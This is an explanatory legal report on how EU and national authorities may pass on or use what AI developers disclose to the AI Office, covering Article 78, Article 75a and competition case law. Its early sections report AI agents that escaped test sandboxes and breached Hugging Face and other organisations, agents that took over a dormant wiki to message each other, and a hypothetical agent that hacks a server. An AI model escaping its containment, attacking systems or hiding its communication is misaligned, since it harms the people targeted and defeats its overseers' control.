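# Onward use of AI developer disclosures by other EU and national authorities

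## What developers tell the AI Office, and who else might want it

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the companies behind large AI models to give information about those models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Onward use is the use of that information by an authority, or for a purpose, that the company did not have in mind when it supplied it. For example, a national privacy regulator might open a case based on an incident report, or a prosecutor might ask for the logs that came with it. Whether they may do so depends partly on the AI Act's confidentiality rules and partly on the law that governs each authority.

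The Act uses the term "provider" for a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, though the everyday word is "developer". A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the usual example.

### The AI Office is the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. Article 3(47) of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* reproduces, defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission set up the Office within its digital policy department by a decision of 24 January 2024. The preamble to that decision leaves the other departments' functions unchanged.

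The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a developer that writes to the Office is writing to the Commission. Another department of the Commission enforces EU competition law. The Office has no legal personality of its own, so an assurance from it can bind only the Commission, if it binds anyone.

### What the Office receives

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model and what their evaluations found, unless the model is open-source and carries no systemic risk. They hand over the documentation on request, often on the standard Model Documentation Form. The European Commission's *Article 53* entry lists both the AI Office and the national competent authorities as recipients, so the legislature did not reserve this material for the AI Office. The same article puts all of it, including trade secrets, under the confidentiality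 rules of Article 78.

Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists model evaluation first among the extra duties. Many large developers meet these duties through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code's chairs describe it, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Signatories send the Office a safety framework that explains how the company assesses and limits risk across its models. They also send a safety report on each new model by the time it goes on the market, with the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable.

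Article 55 also requires providers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Under the Code, a report should cover the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model's role and the root cause. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives two of the Code's deadlines: five days for a cybersecurity breach, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

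According to the European Commission's *Article 91* entry, the Commission can also request the documentation a provider already has to keep and any additional information needed to assess compliance. Each request has to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider stays fully responsible for what they send. Before any formal request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, in which they can presumably exchange a good deal of information.

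Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when documents are not enough to show whether the provider complies or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can request API access and source code. The Commission's file then contains its own test results as well as the developer's account.

Developers also make some disclosures voluntarily. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* presents the offer as a sign of how far EU regulators depend on companies volunteering access. In practice, it is not always clear whether a disclosure is voluntary or required. For example, lawyers currently disagree about whether developers are legally required to report incidents involving a model that never reached the market. The distinction matters because European courts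 treat compelled statements differently from voluntary ones.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They allow it to demand documents, run evaluations, seek access to models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit that would use these powers had 36 staff.

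The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but would not name the recipients. The questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies separately received questions about copyright. According to Euractiv,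 if a developer does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine if it does not answer that one either.

By then the Office had incidents to ask about. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) described tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said one of its own models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

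On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, adds a detail that matters for onward use: the Office sent formal requests after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen's summary of the topics (security, external evaluation, monitoring of use) is close to what she had told Euractiv in August, so the press may be conflating two rounds of questions. The Commission followed up in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier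 models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it had never released. The European policy think tank cep concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the reporting duty may not cover such a case. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed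 the incident to the AI Office in any event.

### A hypothetical file

The replies to these requests are not public, so this section uses an invented case. Suppose a developer sells a systemic-risk model in the EU and is testing a new agent, a version of the model that can act on computers by itself. During a test, the agent gains access to the internet and breaks into another company's server. The developer stops it, investigates, and files a serious incident report with the AI Office. The report includes activity logs, which contain personal data about users in the EU, and an annex on the computing set-up, which describes an exclusive deal between the developer and a cloud partner.

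The AI Office wants this file to judge whether the developer assessed and controlled the risk properly. Four other kinds of authority could also find useful information in it.

A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks whether AI systems on its market comply with the AI Act. If a product on sale in its country runs on the same model, the account of how the agent escaped is relevant to whether that product is safe. A data protection authority, which enforces the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would want the logs. A competition enforcer, which may be a national authority or the Commission, would mainly want the annex. A prosecutor would want the chain of events, since breaking into someone else's computer system is a crime in every member state, although proving that a person intended the break-in could be harder.

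The prosecutor's interest is plausible. Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems to law enforcement before anyone at the company knew whose models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The sanctions differ a lot. Percentages in the table are of worldwide annual turnover. Where the law gives both a percentage and a fixed sum, the maximum penalty for a large company is the higher of the two.

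| Authority | Law | Highest sanction | For a company with €10 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (the Commission) | AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million | €300 million |
| Market surveillance authority | AI Act, rules on AI systems | 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches | €700 million; €300 million |
| Data protection authority | GDPR | 4% or €20 million | €400 million |
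| Competition enforcer | Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | 10%; national law may go higher | €1 billion |
| Prosecutor, through the courts | National criminal law, including hacking offences under Directive 2013/40/EU | Prison for individuals: the national maximum must be at least two years for the basic offences, minor cases aside, and five for the gravest; company fines vary by country | No common figure |

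Developers risk more than fines. The law firm Latham & Watkins, writing about the AI Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, also lists orders, restrictions on distribution, withdrawal of the product, publicity and civil claims from users. As the table shows, the developer in the hypothetical file reported to an authority that has a lower maximum fine than the privacy regulator or the competition enforcer and cannot send anyone to prison.

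### Passing on, proving, and knowing where to look

"Can they use it?" runs three questions together, and the answers can differ for the same document.

One question is whether the AI Office may pass the information on. That depends on its duty of professional secrecy, the exceptions to that duty, and any provision that obliges or allows it to share.

Another question is whether the authority that receives the information may use it as evidence, that is, rely on it in a decision or put it before a court. Even after a lawful transfer, the receiving authority's own procedural law may limit use of a document to the purpose for which it was first collected, or may protect a company from having its compelled answers used against it.

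An authority can also use a disclosure as a lead. Suppose a competition official learns of the exclusive cloud deal from the annex to the incident report. She uses her own powers to request the contract from the cloud partner and builds her case on it. Her decision never cites the report, but without the report she would not have known what to ask for. A ban on using the report as evidence would not obviously stop her, and the developer might have trouble showing that the report had played any part.

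For a developer deciding how much to write, the biggest practical worry of the three is probably that a disclosure will give another authority a lead. Authorities with their own investigative powers seldom need someone else's document once they know what to look for.

### The firewall idea

A firewall here is a rule or promise that safety disclosures will not be used for enforcement. The argument for one is old and comes from fields where people learn more from near-misses than from accidents. People who expect to be punished for what they report will report less, report later, or have lawyers strip the substance from their reports. In aviation, Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires member states not to bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements that they learn of only through the reporting system, although national criminal law takes precedence over this protection.

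*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats a reporting system's goal, the enforcement of the duty to report, the anonymity of reporters and what happens after a report as separate design choices. A firewall between learning from reports and enforcement is a choice about what happens after a report, so a system can have one and still impose heavy fines for failing to report. The EU's system for general-purpose models has the fines but no firewall, since the same office reads the incident reports and investigates the companies. The closest it comes to reassuring companies is a statement, attributed to the Commission by act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That is much weaker than a firewall because it leaves every authority free to act on the facts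 reported.

One worry is that a promise by the AI Office not to use incident reports against the companies that file them might be worth little if the same reports could still reach a privacy regulator, competition enforcer or prosecutor who had promised nothing. An equally serious worry is that a rule protecting the facts in a report, and not just the document, would let a company shield itself from a privacy or hacking case by being the first to write those facts down, even though the people whose data is in the logs never agreed to that.

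It is hard to tell how much fear of onward use already shapes what developers report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September, established that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had accused the agents of trying to exploit a security flaw there, which OpenAI said it could not confirm. Euractiv suggested that a narrow reading of "serious incident" explained the lack of a report, and did not mention other authorities. The article also says OpenAI did not report a second episode, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. But The Next Web has better evidence on that episode, since it cites a named Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when.

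Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, brought both episodes to light. The Office evidently depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it, and Regnier said an incident report has to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures a company plans to take. That precision would also make the report useful to everyone else in the table.

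## What the AI Act's confidentiality rules allow

A single confidentiality provision, *Article 78* of the AI Act, covers everything in the hypothetical file, from the activity logs to the annex on the cloud deal. It binds the Commission, the market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify products (notified bodies) and anyone else involved in applying the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2025 under Article 113, a year before the Commission could fine a model provider. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change it.

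### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires authorities to keep information confidential in a way that protects five interests in particular: trade secrets and other intellectual property, including source code; the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits; public and national security; criminal and administrative proceedings; and classified information. Only the first is clearly the developer's own interest. The protection of proceedings can work against a developer, because it is meant to prevent leaks from undermining a case, for example by warning a suspect, and not to keep documents out of the case.

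Article 78 also adopts the exceptions to trade secret protection in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, including those for journalism and whistleblowing.

The Act's preamble gives the reason for the duty. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167* entry, confidentiality is meant to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between national and EU authorities. By that reasoning, authorities protect confidential information partly so that they can share it with each other. The recital does not mention encouraging companies to be candid.

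Paragraph 2 allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk from AI systems and for exercising their powers under the Act and under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products. They must protect the data against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

The necessity test applies to requests, so it gives little protection to a developer that sends too much. If the developer in the hypothetical file volunteers the annex on its cloud deal, it can't complain later that the AI Office did not need it. The Commission seems to read paragraph 2 as covering models, although the wording refers to AI systems. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission tests models and fines their providers, applies paragraph 2 to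 the outside experts who do the testing.

The deletion duty is the closest Article 78 comes to purpose limitation. If an authority has to delete data once they are no longer needed for the original purpose, it would have trouble justifying keeping them for an unrelated case. But the duty does not forbid a second use while the original purpose still applies, which can be for years. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from the conduct in question to fine a model provider. Each request for information or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court, so the AI Office could plausibly keep an incident report for a decade.

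Under paragraph 3, authorities that exchange information in confidence must consult the national authority that supplied it before disclosing it. The same sentence also requires consulting the deployer (the organisation that uses the AI system) and adds conditions about police, border and asylum systems and about threats to security. The grammar makes it unclear whether those conditions apply to the whole rule or only to consulting the deployer.

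Either way, the Act requires consultation but not consent, and the developer has no say. More surprisingly, the AI Office has no say either, because the right to be consulted belongs to the "originating national competent authority". When the Office sends a document to a national regulator, this paragraph of the Act gives the Office no control over what the regulator does next. To get that control, the Office has to agree terms with the regulator first.

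Paragraph 3 also sets a much stricter rule for police, immigration or asylum authorities that are themselves the providers of certain high-risk systems. The technical documentation must stay on their premises, and only market surveillance staff with security clearance may see it. This shows that the legislature could write tight controls, but it wrote none like these for AI companies.

Paragraph 4 matters most for onward use. It preserves the existing rights and duties of the Commission, the member states and "their relevant authorities" to exchange information and circulate warnings. It also preserves the duties of "the parties concerned" to provide information under national criminal law, so prosecutors keep their ordinary powers. Nobody can therefore use paragraphs 1 to 3 to block an otherwise lawful transfer.

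However, paragraph 4 does not create a right to share, so an official who wants to send the incident report to a privacy regulator needs a rule elsewhere that requires or permits it. "Relevant authorities" is not limited to AI regulators, so a privacy or competition authority could well qualify if another law lets it receive the information.

Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements, and the Commission or member state must have a confidentiality arrangement with the other country that guarantees an adequate level of secrecy. The developer does not have to agree. Many of the largest developers are American, so in principle an incident report written for EU regulators could reach a US regulator. Paragraph 5 does not require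 the foreign regulator to make any commitment about how it will use the information.

### Confidentiality and use

Article 78 mostly controls who may see a document and how carefully they must keep it, but it has no general rule on what a lawful recipient may do with the document. Suppose a data protection authority lawfully receives the logs from the hypothetical file and finds that the developer kept users' conversations for longer than it had told them it would. If the authority opens a GDPR case and keeps trade secrets out of its published decision, it has respected the confidentiality of the logs, even though the developer supplied them for a different reason.

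The Act depends on this distinction. Article 77 lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents from market surveillance authorities when the bodies need them to fulfil their own mandates. Article 77(4), in Osborne Clarke's text, applies Article 78 to whatever they receive. If Article 78 allowed information to be used only for enforcing the AI Act, these bodies could not use the documents to fulfil the mandates for which they obtained them.

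The distinction also matters inside the Commission. Article 78 binds "the Commission", not the AI Office alone. If the Office passes the cloud annex to the competition department, it is therefore not obvious that this discloses the annex to anyone new. Any obstacle to sharing it would have to come from a rule on how the information may be used.

### The limit on use for AI systems

In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It made the AI Office the only AI Act supervisor of certain AI systems, meaning the products people use rather than the models inside them. It also added a new Article 75a, which gives the Office power to investigate those products. Under paragraph 8 of the AI Act's *Article 75a*, information that the Office collects under that article "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation".

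This is real purpose limitation, but how far it goes depends on the details of the wording.

The rule in Article 75a covers information "collected pursuant to this Article". This includes answers to information requests, records that officials copy during an inspection, and explanations that the Office orders a company to give. It should also include answers to a "simple request", because the Office still collects them under Article 75a even though the company is free not to answer. The rule probably doesn't cover documents that a company sends without being asked.

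Incident reports probably fall outside Article 75a too. Providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office must report serious incidents to the Office, but the European Commission's *Article 75* entry places that duty in Article 75(1a). The Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. This will mostly matter from December 2027, when the main rules on high-risk systems start to apply.

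The clause does not specify whom it binds, but the limit is probably better read as applying to anyone who receives the information. Article 75a(7) requires the Office to share what it learns from certain monitoring work with national authorities, and it would be odd if the limit stopped applying once the Office did so.

"The purpose of this Regulation" is also wider than the purpose of a particular request. The AI Office could use what it learns about one product in a case about another, or in a case about the underlying model, since both would be AI Act cases. A privacy regulator might go further and argue that a GDPR case serves the Act's purpose too, because Article 1 includes a high level of protection for fundamental rights among the Act's aims.

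Recital 32 of the amending law makes that argument difficult. Authorities may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. The recital thus treats platform enforcement as a separate purpose, even though the Digital Services Act also aims to protect fundamental rights. Privacy enforcement is presumably a separate purpose as well.

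Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles they accompany. As worded, recital 32 covers information obtained under any part of the AI Act, so it might also protect a model provider from the Commission's platform enforcers. It offers no direct protection from privacy regulators, competition enforcers or prosecutors.

### No equivalent clause for models

The articles on general-purpose models contain no clause like Article 75a(8). Articles 53 and 55, which require the technical documentation and the incident reports, each apply Article 78 but add no rule on how the information may be used. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission, with supporting information, within two weeks of its model meeting the test for systemic risk or of learning that it will. The article protects trade secrets in the Commission's published list of such models,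 but it also has no rule on use.

Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act set conditions on how the Commission obtains information, but neither restricts what it may do with that information afterwards. Under Article 91, for example, a request for information must state its purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* entry, the Commission may test a model only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and must give reasons when it requests access. The Digital Omnibus changed dozens of provisions but left both articles unchanged.

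| Information | Provision | Express limit on use |
|---|---|---|
| Notification that a model has systemic risk | Article 52 | None |
| Technical documentation of a model | Article 53 | None |
| Incident reports on a systemic-risk model | Article 55 | None |
| Answers to information requests about a model | Article 91 | None, but the request must state its purpose |
| Results of the Commission's tests of a model | Article 92 | None, but testing has two permitted aims |
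| Information the AI Office collects about systems it supervises | Article 75a | AI Act purposes only |
| Incident reports on high-risk systems it supervises | Article 75(1a) | None, on a literal reading |

### ChatGPT and the model behind it

OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the GPT models that power it. Under the Act, ChatGPT is an AI system and the GPT models are general-purpose models. The AI Office supervises the models under the Act's rules for models. It supervises ChatGPT under Article 75, because the same company develops the system and the model. There are exceptions. For example, a national authority would supervise a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI built into a medical device or supplied for use in running critical infrastructure.

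Suppose the AI Office wants to ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT reveals private details about real people. If it asks under Article 75a, to supervise the product, it may use the answer only for the purpose of the AI Act. If it asks under Article 91, to check how OpenAI assessed the model's risks, no express limit applies to how it uses the answer. OpenAI might include the same paragraph in both replies. An authority that lawfully obtained the paragraph from the Article 91 reply could then argue that Article 75a(8) did not apply to its copy.

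OpenAI cannot choose the more protective route, because the AI Office decides which power to use. Both articles require the Office to state the legal basis in its request, so a company can tell which rules apply. The request's title may not match that legal basis. The August 2026 requests were titled "Simple request for information", a term that appears in Article 75a but not in Article 91. However, they went to companies as model providers, so they presumably rested on Article 91.

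If another company builds its own chatbot on a GPT model, a national authority would usually supervise that chatbot. Article 75a(8) covers only information that the AI Office collects with its own powers, so it would not protect what the company told the national authority.

### What the implementing regulation adds

The Commission adopted the implementing regulation on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks after the Digital Omnibus. The regulation covers access and disclosure at length, but the Commission did not take the opportunity to limit its own use of model files.

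Besides source code, the Commission may ask for access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission looked at. This is reasonable, because a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. But the company may then never know exactly what the Commission saw, which would make it harder to prove that a later case against it started from that access.

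The regulation's only express limit on use applies to people outside the Commission, not to the Commission itself. Once the Commission has sent a provider its preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the file. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the unredacted documents, while the provider gets redacted ones. Under Article 8(10), all of them may use the documents only in those proceedings or in related court or administrative proceedings about the AI Act. In the hypothetical case, this would stop the developer's lawyers from using a copy of the cloud partner's contract from the Commission's file in a commercial dispute.

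Article 9 restricts only what the Commission may disclose. It may not disclose business secrets or other confidential information obtained for the purposes of proceedings, unless the AI Act or the rules on file access provide otherwise. Because of that exception, all the sharing provisions of the AI Act still apply. The Commission may also disclose a document if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company at least a week to object.

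Article 9 also applies only to information obtained for proceedings that the Commission has formally opened. The Commission can use its investigative powers before opening proceedings, as it did when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Until it opens proceedings, the protection of their replies depends on Article 78 and the general duty of professional secrecy. It is unclear whether Article 9 would cover the replies retroactively if the Commission opened proceedings and put them in the file.

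A company that voluntarily supplies documents for the proceedings thereby agrees that others may see them through file access. If the Commission asks a company to mark its confidential passages and the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The developer in the hypothetical case would be wise to mark the cloud annex before sending it.

### Did the legislature mean to leave models out?

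The simplest explanation for the missing clause is that the legislature did not want one. In July 2026 it wrote a limit on use into Article 75a and a consent rule for platform enforcement into a recital. It evidently knew how to restrict use, but it did not do so in the articles on models. Other parts of the Act fit this explanation. National authorities can also request model documentation, and Article 75(3) requires the Office to supply model information to a market surveillance authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without it.

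This inference is weaker than it looks, because the model articles date from 2024 and what the legislature did for AI systems two years later is poor evidence of what it meant at the time. Article 75a and the articles that follow it also form a fairly complete enforcement code, with rules on inspections, binding commitments, file access and time limits. The model rules were much less detailed from the start, and the Commission had to supply detailed rules on file access and time limits through its implementing regulation. The missing clause may therefore be an oversight.

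An argument for an unwritten limit would probably start with the purpose that the Commission must state in each request. Requiring a stated purpose would achieve little if the Commission could then use the answer for a different one. The opposing argument is that the purpose is stated so that the company can check, at the time of the request, whether the Commission is entitled to ask, and that it does not permanently restrict how the answer is used.

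Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU gives the argument some support. It forbids current and former EU officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, their business relations and their costs. This rule too is worded as a limit on disclosure, but in a 1992 competition case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice took professional secrecy to rule out some uses of information as well, even by authorities that held it lawfully.

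General principles of EU law support the same conclusion. The Commission has only the powers that the treaties and EU legislation give it, and when it compels a company to hand over information, the demand must be proportionate to a lawful aim. If it may compel additional answers only to assess compliance with the AI Act, using that power to build a competition case would let it avoid the conditions that competition law places on its investigators.

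The argument for an unwritten limit seems fairly strong for answers that the Commission compels under Article 91 and for its own test results under Article 92, because the Act ties both to a purpose. It is weaker for incident reports, which developers must send without a request, and weaker still for material that they volunteer. This is awkward for developers because other authorities would probably want to see incident reports most. Even if a limit applied, it might only stop an authority from relying on a document as evidence, not from using it as a lead. The courts have had little chance to settle these questions because the Commission's enforcement powers over models are so new.

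### Personal data in the file

Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, the EU institutions' version of the GDPR, sets a written purpose limit for personal data, and the Commission must follow it when handling the logs in the hypothetical file. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as reworded in July 2026, leaves that regulation intact, apart from special provisions on correcting bias and on supervised testing schemes.

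Under Article 4 of Regulation 2018/1725, the Commission must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later process it in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Article 6 lists what the Commission must consider before using the data for a new purpose: how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and whether there are safeguards such as encryption. The Commission does not need to make this assessment if those people consent, or if an EU law that meets certain conditions provides for the new use.

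Article 9 adds conditions for sending personal data to an authority in a member state. Broadly, the recipient must need the data for a public task or a specific purpose in the public interest. If the Commission initiates the transfer, it must show that the transfer is necessary and proportionate.

Sending the logs to a market surveillance authority that is checking a product built on the same model would probably satisfy these rules, because the new purpose is close to the old one. Sending them to a prosecutor is harder to justify without a specific legal basis, since a criminal investigation is a very different purpose and could have serious consequences for anyone the logs identify. Sending them to a data protection authority is somewhere in between, because the authority would be enforcing a different law but doing so to protect the people whose data is in the logs. The recipient then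 has to comply with the GDPR or, for criminal investigations, with national rules based on Directive (EU) 2016/680.

Regulation 2018/1725 protects individuals, not companies. Trade secrets are not usually personal data, and neither is a description of a security failure that identifies nobody. The Commission could often remove names and other identifying details from the report and send the rest, and the developer would have little basis for objecting under the Regulation. The redacted report would usually still include the account of how the agent escaped, which is probably the developer's main concern.

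## Using information as evidence and using it as a lead

The AI Act has few rules on how another authority may use what it learns from an incident report, but the EU courts have dealt with much the same problem in competition cases since the 1980s. Roughly, they have ruled that an authority may not prove its case with information that a company supplied for a different purpose, but may open a case because of it.

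### The Spanish Banks case

The leading judgment is the Court of Justice's *Dirección General de Defensa de la Competencia v Asociación Española de Banca* (1992), usually called Spanish Banks. Spain's competition directorate had accused seven banks and their trade association of breaking a 1963 Spanish competition law over certain services and commissions.

The European Commission already held two sets of papers from the banks. The first contained their answers to requests for information that the Commission had sent from March 1987 under Regulation 17, which then governed its competition investigations. The second was a form the banks filed in March 1988, in which they asked the Commission either to confirm that it saw no reason to act or to grant an exemption from the ban on restrictive agreements. Regulation 17 required the Commission to send copies of the most important documents to national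 authorities. The banks said that these papers, not the directorate's own enquiries, had prompted the Spanish case.

The Spanish tribunal hearing the case thought the directorate could use the papers, but referred the question to the Court of Justice. The Spanish government agreed with the tribunal because it believed national and EU competition law have the same aims. The Commission argued that national authorities could use the papers to enforce EU competition law but not national law. The Court held that a national competition authority could not use the papers as evidence in either kind of case, because national proceedings are separate from the Commission's even when they apply the same treaty articles.

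Regulation 17 clearly covered the banks' answers, because it limited the use of such answers to the request or investigation for which the Commission had obtained them. The Court also relied on two principles that apply well beyond that regulation. The rights of the defence require the Commission to tell a company the purpose and legal basis of a request, and rule out later use of the answer outside that legal context. Professional secrecy prevents officials who lawfully hold information from using it for a different reason, "in the absence of an express provision allowing them to do so".

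Regulation 17 had no such clause for the form, but the Court held that this made no difference. The form mentioned only the Commission's own procedures and did not indicate that anyone else might use what companies wrote. A company that notified an agreement also gained immunity from Commission fines for what it did under the agreement afterwards. That immunity would have been worth much less if a national authority could have fined the company based on its own form.

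The Court then limited this protection. It held that national authorities do not have to suffer "acute amnesia", a phrase it took from the Commission and the Spanish tribunal, and may take what they have read into account when deciding whether to open a case. However, they may not share the information with other national authorities or rely on it in a preliminary investigation or a final decision.

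The Spanish government had objected that a company could stop every national authority from using a fact just by mentioning it in a document sent to Brussels. The Court replied that an authority could still act on the same facts if it proved them with evidence gathered under national law. The protection therefore covers the document but not the facts in it, so a developer could not block other cases about an incident by reporting it.

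The ruling covers only unpublished information. If the Commission fined a developer and described the incident in a published decision, Spanish Banks would not stop other authorities from citing the description.

### Chance finds and deliberate searches

The Court of Justice had already made a similar distinction for documents that inspectors find by chance, in *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989). In October 1983 the Commission inspected several chemical companies over a suspected cartel in polypropylene, a plastic. The information it found led it to suspect the makers of two other plastics, PVC and polyethylene, and in January 1987 it inspected Dow. Dow complained that the Commission had used the 1983 information for a new purpose.

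The Court agreed that the Commission could not use what it found in the first inspections as evidence of something outside their purpose. But the Court held that the Commission could open a new inquiry to "verify or supplement" information it had happened to obtain, because forbidding this would unjustifiably hinder the Commission's work.

Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, later tested the meaning of "happened to obtain". In March 2011 the Commission inspected the company on suspicion that it gave its own subsidiaries better rebates on electricity for trains. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Dawn raids*, the inspectors found documents about a different suspicion, concerning infrastructure managed by its subsidiary DUSS. The Commission issued a second inspection decision while the inspectors were still on the premises, and a third that July.

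Just before the first inspection, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate complaint concerning DUSS, supposedly as background, so the find was not pure luck. Chillin'Competition's *On dawn raids and the ECJ's Judgment in Deutsche Bahn* (2015) reports that Advocate General Wahl, who advised the Court, thought the only plausible explanation was that the inspectors were meant to "keep their eyes peeled". The Court held in 2015 that whatever inspectors learn beforehand must relate only to the subject of their inspection, and it annulled the second and third inspection decisions. Eurojus' *The appeal judgement in Deutsche Bahn AG (C-583/13P)* notes that annulling an inspection decision prevents the Commission from using the evidence it gathered under that decision.

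This is the closest the EU courts have come in these cases to banning the use of information as a lead. Steptoe's *The fine line between fortuitous discovery and fishing expedition* compares it to the American "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, which excludes evidence derived from an illegal search. But the judgment penalises a lead only if the authority obtained it unlawfully, so it does not help a company whose information reached the second authority lawfully.

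Deutsche Bahn could also prove the connection unusually easily. MLGTS's *Case C-583/13 P Deutsche Bahn* (2015) quotes the Court as saying that the timing of the second decision showed that the first inspection had triggered it, and that the third was openly based on the earlier finds. Most companies will find this harder to prove because, as Steptoe points out, they do not normally learn what officials heard before an inspection.

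If an AI Office official notices a suspicious cloud deal while reading an incident report, that would probably count as a chance find. But if colleagues in the competition department ask the Office to add a question about cloud contracts to its next request, the Office would probably be searching for evidence in someone else's case, and a developer who could prove this would have a good argument.

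### Evidence from criminal investigations

The competition cases restrict what an authority may do with a document. The Court of Justice's *WebMindLicenses Kft. v Nemzeti Adó- és Vámhivatal Kiemelt Adó- és Vám Főigazgatóság* (2015) sets out when evidence gathered in one kind of proceeding can be used in another. A Hungarian company had licensed the know-how behind an erotic video site to a company in Madeira, where VAT was lower. The Hungarian tax authorities concluded that the licensor was really running the site from Hungary and demanded back taxes, a fine and late-payment penalties. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-419/14* (2015), these totalled roughly €68 million. The tax authorities' evidence included intercepted communications and seized emails from a criminal investigation that was still under way.

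The Court allowed this on conditions. The interception and seizure had to have a basis in law and be necessary for the criminal investigation. A sufficiently clear law also had to authorise the tax authorities to use the results, and that use had to be necessary in its own right, so the national court had to ask whether they could have got the information in a less intrusive way, such as an ordinary inspection of the company's premises. The company had to be able to see the evidence and respond to it. If any of these conditions was not met, or if the national court could not check how the criminal investigators had obtained the evidence, it had to disregard that evidence. It then had to annul the tax decision if nothing else supported it.

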